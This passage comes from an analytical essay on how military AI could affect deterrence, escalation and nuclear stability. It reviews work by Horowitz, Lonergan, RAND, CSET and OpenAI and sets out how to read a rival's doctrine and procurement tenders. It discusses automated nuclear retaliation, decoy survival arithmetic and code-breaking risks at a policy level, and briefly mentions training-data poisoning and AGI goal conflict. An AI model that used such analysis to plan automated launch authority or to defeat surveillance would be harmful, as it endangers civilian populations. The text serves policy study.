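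Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea. Each side would share information about such systems and notify the other of accidents. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime and thinks the original only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

### Horowitz's reply to the pessimists

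Horowitz objects that many of these arguments depend on states acting against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work, and they test them strictly. In the American military, the difficulty of validating AI is already one of the main obstacles to adopting it. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options, above all over nuclear weapons, so they have good reason to keep decisions away from machines. The people AI might replace also make deadly mistakes, and they are sometimes tired, angry or badly trained.

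Horowitz does not conclude that AI is safe. The pessimists and their critics may each be right at different times, because the danger depends partly on the gap between how well a system works and how well people think it works. New technologies often pass through three stages. The percentages in this table are invented for illustration and show how often a warning program is right.

| Stage | Users believe | In fact | Main danger |
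| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hype period | 95% | 70% | Officers accept a false alarm because they trust the program too much |
| Trust gap | 70% | 95% | Officers ignore the program when it correctly tells them that an alarm is false |
| Calibration | 95% | 95% | Errors from misplaced trust are least likely |

Horowitz considers the hype period the most dangerous for strategic stability. A military might rely on an unready program for early warning, or take risks in a crisis because it overestimates its surveillance. A trust gap often follows, especially after accidents. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature, and their army probably fought worse as a result. More recently, soldiers in a survey preferred air support from crewed aircraft even when drones had identical capabilities.

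Calibration comes with experience and training. Users can be well calibrated even with a program that is right only 60 percent of the time, as long as they know that. Technologies don't always follow the stages. DVD players improved steadily without a wave of hype, and early accidents can make an organisation abandon a technology altogether. Horowitz also allows that a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning, where some extra doubt is a safeguard with few drawbacks.

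Horowitz thinks the danger of accidents is greatest when military AI progresses at a moderate pace, because systems may then be impressive enough to deploy but still have serious faults. Very slow progress is fairly safe because militaries won't deploy systems that plainly don't work, and very fast progress may be fairly safe because the systems soon become reliable.

The other half of the theory is that a state may be tempted by risky automation if it doubts its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after any attack. A state confident in that ability has little to gain from the risk. This would explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia, which sees its conventional forces as inferior, has explored uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz adds that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also find automation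 attractive. The American and Russian cases were well known before the theory appeared, so they don't test it. A better test would be whether states that gain more secure forces over the next decade also become more cautious about AI.

### A state that fears a disarming strike

The reply that militaries want systems that work is least convincing for the states that worry people most. A nuclear command system can fail by launching when nobody ordered it, or by not launching when somebody did. A government with submarines safely at sea cares mainly about preventing the first failure. A government that expects a disarming strike, which would destroy its nuclear forces before it could use them, may care more about the second. Its generals would consider a system defective if it waited for confirmation from a destroyed command post.

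Suppose an automatic system carries a 1 percent chance of a mistaken launch during a crisis. A government that can retaliate from submarines would be taking a grave risk for almost no benefit. But a leader who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of losing the whole arsenal that week might accept the risk, particularly if announcing the system could deter the attack.

The Soviet Union appears to have faced a choice like this. By most accounts, its Perimeter system would contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet military ever fully deployed it. Perimeter used no machine learning and kept people in the launch process, but it shows that a careful military can deliberately design a partly automatic system.

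Horowitz acknowledges a similar weakness in the claim that leaders want to keep control, because that wish can also give a ruler a reason to automate. Dictators often distrust their own soldiers. This may at first make them wary of giving power to machines, but they may later decide that a machine is less likely than a colonel to disobey or join a coup, and that having fewer people between them and the launch button gives them more control.

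Horowitz's theory takes a state's confidence in its second strike as a starting point, but a rival's AI can change that confidence, a problem Horowitz doesn't fully resolve. A state that had no interest in automatic retaliation last year may become interested if a neighbour's AI gets better at finding its missile launchers. The theory would correctly predict this change, but the state would be no safer for its earlier confidence.

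The other problem is that missile warning officers get too little feedback to learn how much to trust a system. Users learn this by seeing a system succeed and fail, as officers who sort images of trucks do every day. Officers in missile warning see false alarms but no nuclear attacks, so they can learn how often the program is wrong when there is no attack, but not how it would perform during one. Frequent software updates would make it harder to judge the program, because some of what the officers had learned about the old version would no longer apply.

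Calibration would not help with surveillance either, because a surveillance program is more dangerous when it works well. Horowitz recognises that some uses of AI would probably undermine second-strike forces if strategists' plans for them fully succeeded. Slower progress is safer for these uses, so the argument that fast progress might reduce accidents should not reassure the ministry.

### Lonergan's doubts about transformation

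Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect AI to change deterrence far more drastically. They have argued that a rival close to building superintelligent AI could create an opening for a disarming preventive strike, and that great powers need a strategy of "mutually-assured AI malfunction" to remain stable. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in such claims. To deter a rival from developing superintelligence, a state would have to recognize when the rival was getting too close, and nobody has reliable signs of that. It would also be assuming that a state can quickly put a new capability to military use.

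Lonergan mainly argues that "military AI" and "deterrence" each cover too many things for one to have a single effect on the other. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, is more worried about instability, but also treats AI as a family of technologies whose effect on the military balance depends on organisations, culture and doctrine as well as the machines.

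Deterrence requires a threat that the rival believes, together with a promise not to carry it out if the rival complies. Lonergan shows that autonomy and speed can strengthen the threat while weakening the promise. If the ministry announced a drone force that would strike within one minute of an invasion, the neighbour would probably believe the threat, because no politician could delay the response. But if one of its patrols crossed the border by mistake, the neighbour couldn't be sure that anyone would stop the drones in time.

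Deterrence often fails because governments misjudge each other. AI that interprets a rival's movements accurately and reliably could prevent some of those mistakes, which may help both sides. A government would still find it hard to advertise its own AI, because showing a rival how a program works may help the rival defeat it, but hiding the program leaves the rival guessing.

Lonergan offers these points as plausible propositions for other researchers to test, and they have the same limits as the pessimists' arguments. But they do make it harder for analysts to defend listing a risk only by writing that AI will "undermine deterrence". Analysts should at least specify which use of AI they mean and whether it would weaken the threat or the reassurance.

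### Whether an AI-enabled attack moves the nuclear threshold

Kunertova argues that a rival would not use nuclear weapons in response to an AI-enabled attack just because AI was involved, though a government might worry that it would. The Atlantic Council examined the question with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, using document research, expert interviews and a closed workshop in Washington. Workshop participants considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones and ranked seven possible responses by how escalatory they seemed.

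The first responses tended to be diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming. Conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, came next. Participants saw economic sanctions as a slower tool. They judged a nuclear explosion designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse to be the least likely and most escalatory response, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

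Kunertova distinguishes two ways of deciding that an attack has crossed a line. Under effects-based logic, only the damage matters. Under means-based logic, some weapons are more serious than others, whatever damage they do. The participants judged AI mostly by its effects, considering the target, the physical damage and the casualties. They thought nearby enemy troops would be more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm. They judged the nuclear pulse partly by means, and worried about breaking the taboo on nuclear use.

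The conclusion seems right within its limits. A president whose port has been attacked will probably care more about how many people died than whether the drones used machine learning. But the workshop studied how NATO might respond to an attack on its own territory, and NATO's reluctance to detonate a nuclear weapon over the Baltic states is not surprising. Moscow's thresholds are the ones that matter to NATO planners. Kunertova notes that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use, and that many experts inside and outside Russia believe a nuclear pulse attack need not follow the same rules as other nuclear strikes.

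The argument also leaves the earlier mechanisms mostly unchallenged, since it concerns deliberate escalation in response to the use of AI in an attack. Kunertova accepts that speed, autonomy and opacity make inadvertent escalation more likely, since hurried leaders may rely on outputs that an enemy has corrupted. The report recommends that NATO agree on thresholds and give commanders authority in advance for situations that leave little time. That could prevent paralysis during a drone attack, but applying the same idea to nuclear launch would be much more dangerous.

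### Four competitions in place of a list of uses

All these arguments start from a use of AI that somebody has already imagined. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) try to reason about uses nobody has thought of yet. They divide war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they then ask what would happen in each contest if AI removed the bottleneck of human brainpower. Some other limit, such as money, physics or missing information, would then decide the contest.

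For quantity against quality, the RAND team uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition that dates from the First World War. In its simplest form, the strength of a force is

strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. In the report's example, 300 superb robotic fighters, each nine times as effective as an enemy drone, meet 950 cheap drones:

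9 × 300² = 810,000

1 × 950² = 902,500

In the model, 950 cheap drones defeat 202 crewed Chinese J-20s, even if the J-20s have a ninefold advantage in quality. The two fleets cost about the same, because the team estimates that a J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. The ratio of nine comes from the German Me 262 jet and the American P-51D propeller fighter in 1945, and the team treats it as roughly the largest advantage in quality that a side could expect against a sophisticated opponent. The model assumes that every aircraft can reach and shoot at the enemy, which may not be true if the drones have short range or few bases. If the result holds, leaders will have many more aircraft they can accept losing, which makes the escalation risks of drones harder to ignore.

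The team expects senior leaders to keep setting goals and local units to keep deciding how to reach them, rather than a single AI general or fully independent swarms taking over. This division still makes sense because headquarters and front-line units each know things the other doesn't. A conventional force organised this way can keep fighting after it loses its headquarters, but the same arrangement for nuclear weapons would mean delegating the authority to launch them.

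AI may eventually favour cyber defenders, because it could help programmers write software with far fewer flaws. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, also concludes that defenders have more to gain from automation, since attackers depend on creative deception. However, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI available in April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more accessible than 2025 language models had, even to people without special expertise. These findings could both be correct if attackers can use new tools at once while defenders need years to replace old software. In the meantime, a military that connects its nuclear command to that old software would be exposed.

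The contest between hiding and finding matters most for second-strike forces. The RAND team thinks AI could thicken the fog of war. It describes "fog of war machines", programs that coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed to avoid satellites. ScienceBlog reports a mathematical reason to expect this to work, which is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a problem that is very hard in its worst cases can be manageable in most cases that come up. The team's simpler argument, that even the most intelligent program can't analyse information it doesn't have, is more persuasive.

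Suppose the ministry adds 360 convincing decoys to its 40 launchers, and the neighbour has 100 missiles, each of which destroys one target. If the neighbour can't tell decoys from launchers, it will destroy about 10 launchers and leave 30. If its software learns to recognise 80 percent of the decoys, it will have only 72 decoys and 40 launchers left to choose from, and the same 100 missiles will destroy about 36 launchers. The launchers' survival depends on the decoys fooling the neighbour, and the ministry may not know when they no longer do.

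The idea is older than the RAND report, and Edward Geist is connected to several versions of it. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal 2019) argued that technologies of misdirection were winning out over the promise of a fully visible battlefield. Lonergan cites Geist for the view that the fog created by AI could help nuclear deterrence hold, and Geist also wrote the RAND report with six others. The argument may well be correct, but this overlap calls for the same caution as the overlap among the published lists.

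Deception is also less reassuring when it hides intentions as well as weapons. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports a warning to that effect from an American special operations leader. The ministry's decoys would protect its launchers on an ordinary day, but if all 360 drove out of their garages during a crisis, the neighbour's software might report that the whole missile force was preparing to fire.

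## What a rival's writings and purchases reveal, and what can still surprise

A ministry can work out from causal arguments which uses of AI would be dangerous, but not which of them its neighbour has in mind. For evidence of the neighbour's intentions, it can read what the neighbour publishes. Even secretive armed forces write doctrine (official guidance on how to fight), let officers publish in journals, and advertise for suppliers. Analysts looking for signs of the program that finds missile launchers would get a different clue from each kind of document.

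| Document | What the analysts might find | What it would suggest | How it could mislead them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctrine | A manual tells commanders to locate mobile launchers within an hour | The army wants the capability | The manual may describe a hope for 2035 |
| Journal article | Two officers complain that snow confuses the image software | Somebody has tried it | The officers may know only an old version |
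| Tender | A missile unit asks for software that recognises trucks | The unit has a task and some money | The unit may never get a working product |
| Award notice | A firm wins the contract | Somebody is building it | Troops may leave it in a cupboard |
| Patent | The firm registers a way to link sightings into routes | The method exists on paper | Firms patent many things they never sell |
| Exercise | Missile troops practise against moving trucks | Units are training for the task | Planners may have scripted the result |
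| Official statement | The government promises that a human will approve every strike | This is the policy it wants others to believe in | It may be untrue, or lapse in wartime |

Analysts can learn little about military AI from China's doctrine. Xi Jinping has told China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to speed up "intelligentization". But according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for fighting this way, and the definitions remained deliberately vague.

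Official statements can mislead. China describes its satellite TJS-3 as a test of communications technology, but the satellite has repeatedly approached other countries' spacecraft. The Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), concludes that Beijing may have hidden the satellite's real mission.

Analysts' inferences are more reliable when several signs support the same conclusion. The Pentagon infers that China is preparing to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. Its evidence includes China's infrared satellites, large radars that could confirm what the satellites detect, and a December 2024 exercise in which troops fired several long-range missiles in quick succession. Software in a command post produces far fewer such signs, so people who study military AI rely much more on text.

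### What Chinese authors think is holding the PLA back

Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied how Chinese defence experts rate their own country's progress. Bresnick searched a large Chinese journal database for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts combined AI with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", read 130 relevant articles in full, then concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors from the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of these, engineers and researchers in the arms industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The remaining 11 had other authors or gave no affiliation.

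Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead. One group at Tsinghua University wrote that military AI in China "is still in its infancy", which Bresnick suspects is an exaggeration. Many of the complaints are quite specific, though:

- **Data:** Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy said that some military data is on paper and seldom reaches a computer. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label reliably, because the enemy would be trying to deceive the sensors.
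- **Sensors:** A vice chairman of the Chinese sensor industry's own alliance wrote that its products were well below the best foreign ones.
- **Communications:** Jamming can cut the links to drones, and underwater vehicles can hardly communicate over long distances at all.
- **Security:** An enemy could tamper with the training data, and the PLA might not know that anyone had entered its networks.
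- **Standards and testing:** Developers work without common standards, and nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

A ministry could use a list like this to guess how a rival's program would fail. For instance, if the rival trained a launcher-detection program on footage from its own exercises, that footage may not include any decoys built by a determined adversary.

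Chinese authors take a professional risk if they criticise the PLA openly. Bresnick therefore also counted recommendations as evidence of weakness, on the theory that an author who cannot call Chinese sonar poor may write that China should develop better sonar. This is sensible, but it probably counts some routine advice as criticism, since even a navy with good sonar would want better sonar.

### What the same authors fear

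Many of Bresnick's authors worried about handing decisions to machines, although some American discussions have assumed that the Chinese military would do so without much worry. They wrote that AI is hard to explain and predict, that commanders might lose control of it, and that it might attack civilians or friendly troops. Most of those cited thought that AI and related technologies could damage strategic stability by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and arms races and by making escalation harder to control.

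*Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) described these fears in more detail. Authors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expected large-scale military use of AI to make crises more uncertain and harder to control. Others warned that autonomous systems could push the two sides towards "infinite escalation", or that states racing to keep up would deploy systems before testing them properly. Nearly every article that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to stop.

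These views conflict with what the PLA teaches. Its theorists have long held that China can control a conventional crisis and profit from it, and official guidance from 2013 treats measured escalation as politically useful. If the journal articles are right, that confidence is out of date. Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach, and warned against reading the articles as authoritative guidance. A foreign minister who relied on them could therefore overestimate how cautious China would be.

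The search terms also limit what the numbers can show. Somebody who writes about AI and strategic stability is likely to think that AI affects strategic stability, usually for the worse. The study establishes that such fears are common among Chinese specialists who write about the subject, but not how common they are among officers who buy drones and never write about deterrence. The escalation article, which reviews "over 50" papers, also seems to rest on much the same collection, so it adds detail rather than independent confirmation.

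### How American AI looks from China

Chinese fears of American AI go beyond the tracking of missiles and submarines that Stokes reported to Congress. Some authors in Bresnick's sample worried that states would use cyber and autonomous weapons against nuclear weapons or the systems that deliver and command them. Others thought cyberattacks could start or widen a war because they happen so fast and no country can fully protect itself. Any side could create these dangers, but they matter most to the side that believes it is behind.

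The rival's writers also study American failures. One group discussed a 2011 cyberattack involving Predator and Reaper drones at a base in Nevada, and concluded that even the most advanced militaries are vulnerable. Others claimed that the United States had delayed expanding its uncrewed forces because its existing systems could not work together.

Chinese experts who argue that the United States is ahead rely heavily on publicly reported American tests. American officials and firms have good reasons to publicise the tests that go well, so a Chinese reader may overestimate what American units can do, just as an American reader of Chinese plans may overestimate the PLA. Experts in each country have worried that the other is ahead, and both groups can use that fear to ask for more money.

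### What the PLA asks suppliers for

Tenders are closer to action than articles because the unit issuing one has to say what it wants and find money for it. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The team used keywords and an American language model to select and translate the documents, then read a large subset, checking the original Chinese. They concentrated on command, communications, surveillance, targeting and cyber operations.

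Some requests are surprisingly frank. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of fake video, sound and text in at least ten languages, with tools for replacing people's faces. Other requests were for programs that calculate a satellite's orbit. Many were for programs that find things under water, including AI to sharpen sonar data or draw small objects in three dimensions.

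In a 2021 procurement study, CSET predicted that the PLA would keep investing in AI over the next five to ten years to erode the American advantage in undersea warfare. The undersea requests in the new tenders suggest that CSET was right about what the PLA would try to buy, but tenders cannot show whether Chinese forces are now any better at finding American submarines.

Some less dramatic requests may matter most to a ministry worried about a crisis. Several units wanted software that would collect news, social media and business data from around the world and predict unrest or political tension. Probasco and colleagues point out that if Chinese leaders come to rely on such programs, other governments will have to rethink how they send signals. A program might give less weight to a minister's calming speech about a border than to 10,000 angry posts about it.

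CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined who won contracts in 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. Of 3,789 bidders, 1,560 won at least one contract, and 25 won 23 percent of the contracts. State-owned arms companies and military research institutes dominated the top of the list. But among the 338 organisations with at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. A foreign government that watches only the traditional arms makers will miss many suppliers.

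The sums are small, averaging about 256,000 dollars across the 2,090 notices that gave a value (535.5 million dollars in total). That would pay for a prototype or some equipment, but hardly for a system across a whole army. Probasco and colleagues likewise found no requests for major weapons, and many of their tenders had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which points to experiments. The number of award notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although McFaul and colleagues give the rise as 16 percent.

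Reuters found similar traces. It saw a dozen tenders from PLA bodies in one year that indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's rival model Qwen. But it could not verify every tender that another research group had collected. Outsiders also have difficulty verifying the CSET collection, because the original tenders are no longer online and the team withheld references to specific documents as too sensitive.

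### How sure the Pentagon is

The Department of War can draw on secret intelligence, so its choice of words deserves attention. American intelligence agencies use a standard scale, set out in a 2015 directive, that ties such words to ranges of probability. If the Pentagon's authors follow it, three of their judgements translate like this:

| Judgement about China | Wording | Standard meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
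| The PLA is working to add more AI to its wargaming | "almost certainly" | 95–99% |
| Missiles in its new silo fields are meant for launch on warning | "very likely" | 80–95% |
| It made progress towards launch on warning in 2024 | "probably" | 55–80% |

The first judgement is the most confident and also requires the least to be true. It would still be true if the PLA were working hard on AI for wargames but making no progress.

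The passages on language models have a similar gap. As quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*, the Pentagon states flatly that Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones in 2024 and that such models are useful for writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. But on military use, it says only that China's links between civilian and military research give the PLA "an opportunity" to build recent private-sector advances into its systems. A hurried reader could mistake this for a finding that the PLA had done so.

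Even with access to secret intelligence, the Pentagon has made unreliable estimates of weapons that are easier to watch than military AI. In 2020 it expected China's stockpile of nuclear warheads, then in the low 200s, to double within a decade. By 2024 the stockpile had reached the low 600s.

### From a wish to a working system

A tender shows what someone in a large organisation wanted at the time. Probasco and colleagues say their documents do not show whether suppliers produced anything that worked or whether units adopted it. They also decided against counting tenders by military task, since many were too vague or covered several tasks. That makes it hard to tell whether a striking use, such as deepfakes, is a higher priority than a routine one, such as weather forecasting.

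Secrecy distorts the picture further. Suppose the neighbour has 100 AI projects, of which 20 will reach its troops and 80 are experiments that will go nowhere. It keeps most of the important ones secret, publishing tenders for 5 of the 20 and 60 of the 80. The ministry's analysts then see 65 projects, and

5 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.08

so only 8 percent of what they see will ever matter, compared with 20 percent of all the projects. If they treat every tender as a future weapon, they will be badly frightened by experiments. If they learn to discount tenders, they will still know nothing about the 15 serious projects that nobody advertised.

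Analysts may also read their own plans into a rival's. The CSET team sorted Chinese tenders under a Pentagon heading and assumed that any PLA request to study the sea had a military or security purpose. Both choices are defensible, but they make the PLA's priorities look somewhat more American. Translation can have the same effect. Probasco and colleagues warn that the Chinese phrase for "target detection" is also the ordinary term for software that finds objects in pictures. An analyst who expects plans to attack satellites could misread a request for a better telescope as evidence of one.

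Even China's leaders may not know how well their systems work, and a spy who copied the PLA's internal inventory might be copying false entries. The Pentagon describes malfunctioning lids on missile silos, and reports that in March 2024 a vice chairman of China's top military body complained of poor equipment and false reports to the leadership. He was reportedly detained about a year later, during a purge for corruption.

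American experience gives a rough idea of how far use can lag behind ambition. Maven took about nine years to reach 100,000 users. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* (2026), which looks at AI tools for planning and running operations, identifies barriers to wider adoption and stresses access to data, which is close to the Dalian authors' complaint. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared the problem to a feast set before someone whose "jaw is wired shut".

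If data is the main constraint on a rival's military AI, tenders for routine data work may be the best warning. A request to digitise five years of maintenance records, agree on a common file format and train 300 clerks suggests that the buyer expects to use the result, whereas a request for an advanced targeting program suggests ambition. The ministry should probably pay most attention when the same unit buys again, pays for repairs, and then uses the software in an exercise.

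### Surprises that leave no paper trail

A rival's documents can reveal only what it has thought of and written down. A secret breakthrough, a new combination of familiar tools, or faster progress in some other science could still cause strategic surprise.

*AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, gives a good historical example of a secret breakthrough. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it to itself for years before outside researchers described it. The discovery needed no test range or factory. The OpenAI team asks whether AI could similarly make important discoveries inside a data centre, with almost nothing for an outsider to see.

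The team suggests instead measuring what outsiders might be able to see. One measure is how much useful output a country's computers can deliver from AI models at a given quality. Another is how long the government would need to redirect those computers in an emergency. From such figures, the ministry could estimate how many discoveries a rival could attempt, but could not tell what the rival was looking for.

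Combinations are hard to foresee because each part looks harmless. In Ukraine, according to Pruet and colleagues, drones and digital operations together undermined old assumptions about how well large weapons survive. The ministry's launchers could be vulnerable to a similar combination. Suppose the neighbour buys a program that predicts fuel deliveries, another that analyses traffic-camera footage and a third that detects when soldiers' phones stop transmitting. None of the tenders mentions missiles, but together the programs might show which forest road a launcher took last night, even without a picture of it.

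The OpenAI paper calls this the inference of protected information from unprotected information. Anne Neuberger, a former White House official whom the team interviewed, worried that enemies would find American forces through patterns in their operations. Even without knowing anything about the neighbour's plans, the ministry could test itself for this weakness by giving its own analysts only public data and asking them to find the launchers.

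### A century of submarine science in ten years

AI could also cause a surprise by speeding up a science that matters to war. The OpenAI team illustrates this with submarines. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years later, researchers will have made

10 × 10 = 100

years of progress at the old rate, so the sensors of 2040 will be as good as planners had expected for 2130. The US Navy is planning twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles. Pruet and colleagues calculate that before the last of them first deploys, the science will be fifty years beyond what its designers expected at the end of its life. That implies retirement in about 2080.

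The conclusion depends heavily on the tenfold speed-up. If AI only doubled the pace, the sensors of 2040 would match those expected for 2050, and the designers would have plenty of margin. For the sensors of 2040 to reach the level expected for 2080, researchers would have to make fifty years of progress in ten, a fivefold speed-up.

A tenfold speed-up in thinking would not automatically produce that. Suppose half of the work in undersea sensing is analysis, which AI makes ten times faster, and the other half is building instruments and testing them at sea, which takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is

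1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

and ten years bring about 18 years of progress. Even infinitely fast analysis could only double the pace. For a fivefold speed-up, AI would have to make about 89 percent of the work ten times faster. It might manage that if robots took over much of the laboratory work, but ships would still have to lay the sensors, and Horowitz's doubts about power and communication under water would still apply.

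The paper does describe a plausible route. Superconductors can detect the tiny magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, but they have to be kept very cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. AI was beginning to help search for materials that work at higher temperatures, though as of early 2026 the team knew of no confirmed breakthrough. Such a material would also be useful in hospitals and power grids, so the scientists who found it might not be thinking of submarines, and a ministry that read only military tenders would miss the discovery.

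Some researchers doubted that AI would speed up science much. Pruet and colleagues quote Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI might even slow it down, because better predictions could keep a wrong theory in use for longer. The OpenAI team thought the evidence that AI speeds up science was growing but accepted that few measurements existed. OpenAI also sells the technology, and Horowitz was again among the people interviewed, so the paper is less independent of the rest of the literature than it may look.

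Fear of a breakthrough can be dangerous even if none arrives. In the team's comparison, a state that is behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits come gradually, because it loses more by fighting than by waiting. Striking first becomes more tempting if a small lead could suddenly become decisive. A government that cannot see into its rival's data centres cannot tell which of these situations it faces. Lonergan's objection to Hendrycks and colleagues also applies here, because a state that wanted to strike in time would have to recognise that a breakthrough was near, and nobody knows how to do that.

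### If AI broke a widely used code

The OpenAI paper gives breakthroughs in cryptanalysis, the science of breaking codes, as one example of a disruptive advance, and warns that they could lead to spoofed messages, misperception and escalation. For instance, an AI model in the neighbouring country might find a mathematical weakness in the algorithm the ministry uses to encrypt its orders.

The ministry would probably have very little warning. The work could happen inside a private company's data centre, so the neighbour's army would not have to publish a tender or hold an exercise. An alert analyst might notice the neighbour hurrying to replace its own encryption, but would struggle to guess why.

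Analysts who listed code-breaking as a risk would be right about the danger but could still be surprised, because they could not tell from the list which algorithm would fail or when.

The ministry might not even learn of the break afterwards. A company that found such a weakness might warn its government and then the public, but an intelligence agency might keep it secret, as GCHQ did with its discovery of public-key cryptography.

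The ministry's old messages are also at risk. A neighbour that has been recording encrypted messages for years can keep them until it learns how to read them, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Breaking the algorithm could expose old orders that show where the ministry usually hides its launchers. Changing the algorithm would not protect those orders, so the ministry would have to change the hiding places too.

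A state can prepare for such a break without predicting it. In 2015 the US standards agency NIST announced a competition to develop encryption that could resist quantum computers, before anyone had built one able to break existing encryption. Pruet and colleagues point out that even with trusted new algorithms, organisations would have needed many years to switch. They also worry that AI's growing skill in mathematics could threaten the newer encryption. The ministry can record where it uses each algorithm and practise replacing one before it has to, without knowing which AI model will find which flaw.

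## What expert judgement adds and how accurate it has been

Tenders and journals leave out much of what the ministry wants to know about its neighbour's software. An engineer who has built image-recognition programs may know that snow is easy to correct for. A retired military attaché may remember that the neighbour's missile commander distrusts computers. Governments that need a risk list quickly therefore tend to ask experts, and the list they get depends a good deal on whom they ask and how.

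### Four weeks of mapping for the British government

The clearest published case is the RAND Europe study *Strategic competition in the age of AI*. Britain's defence and foreign ministries commissioned it in March 2024 and gave Black and colleagues four weeks to do the work. The ministries wanted a first overview of the risks and opportunities military AI could create for national strategy, because most earlier research had dealt with battlefield tactics or civilian AI safety.

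The team first ran keyword searches, which found 1,500 sources. They scanned these, kept about 200, and extracted the same kinds of information from each, including how nine countries, among them China and Russia, were trying to regulate military AI. Meanwhile, they interviewed 54 officials and experts online for up to an hour each. They also drew on seven workshops and webinars and two parliamentary inquiries held at about the same time.

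About a third of the interviewees worked for the British government or armed forces. Another 13 worked for technology or arms companies, six of them for Adarga. No interviewee came from a Chinese or Russian organisation, so the team learned about those countries from reading and from outside observers.

The workshops were also not fully independent of the team. James Black, who led the study, spoke at two of the seven, RAND helped to host a third, and Black gave evidence to both parliamentary inquiries. Some of the outside insight therefore probably came from RAND itself. Black and colleagues disclose all this in their annexes, which makes their list easier to judge than one that credits only "expert consultations".

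### Ten priority issues and no likelihoods

The study ended with ten priority issues:

| Level | Issues |
| --- | --- |
| National | Economic disruption and warfare; information manipulation, such as deepfakes; changes in the productivity, size and lethality of armed forces |
| International, by type of actor | Erosion of international rules and institutions; AI-enabled repression and its export; stronger non-state groups, for instance with biological weapons |
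| International, by type of conflict | The balance between attack and defence; escalation; nuclear weapons |
| Wider trend | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across a broad range of tasks, and the chance that its goals conflict with human ones |

The team graded the possible impact of each issue. A "significant" issue could put a country at a disadvantage in competition short of war, a "severe" one could do so in a conventional war, and a "catastrophic" one could lead to a catastrophe or threaten human existence. These grades partly reflect the setting of a harm rather than its size. An attack that ruined a country's banks in peacetime would count as significant, while a modest handicap in a small border war would count as severe.

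Black and colleagues declined to attach likelihoods to the risks because, they explained, multiplying probability by impact makes sense only when analysts are confident about both. When analysts lack that confidence, the team preferred methods that look for the choices a government would regret least across many possible futures, but four weeks was too short to apply them. The team instead picked out the issues that experts found most concerning. Black and colleagues added that much of what people call AI risk would be better described as uncertainty.

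There is a good case for this restraint. If the team had written that military AI had a 15 percent chance of causing a nuclear crisis by 2040, officials would have copied the figure into briefings. Within a year, few readers would have known that it was based on a month of reading and some video calls.

But if the ministry had money to deal with only three of the ten issues, it would have to decide between deepfakes, which already exist, and AGI, which did not exist in 2024. Black and colleagues name both among the issues with the greatest potential impact and don't estimate how likely either is, so their list would give the ministry little help in choosing.

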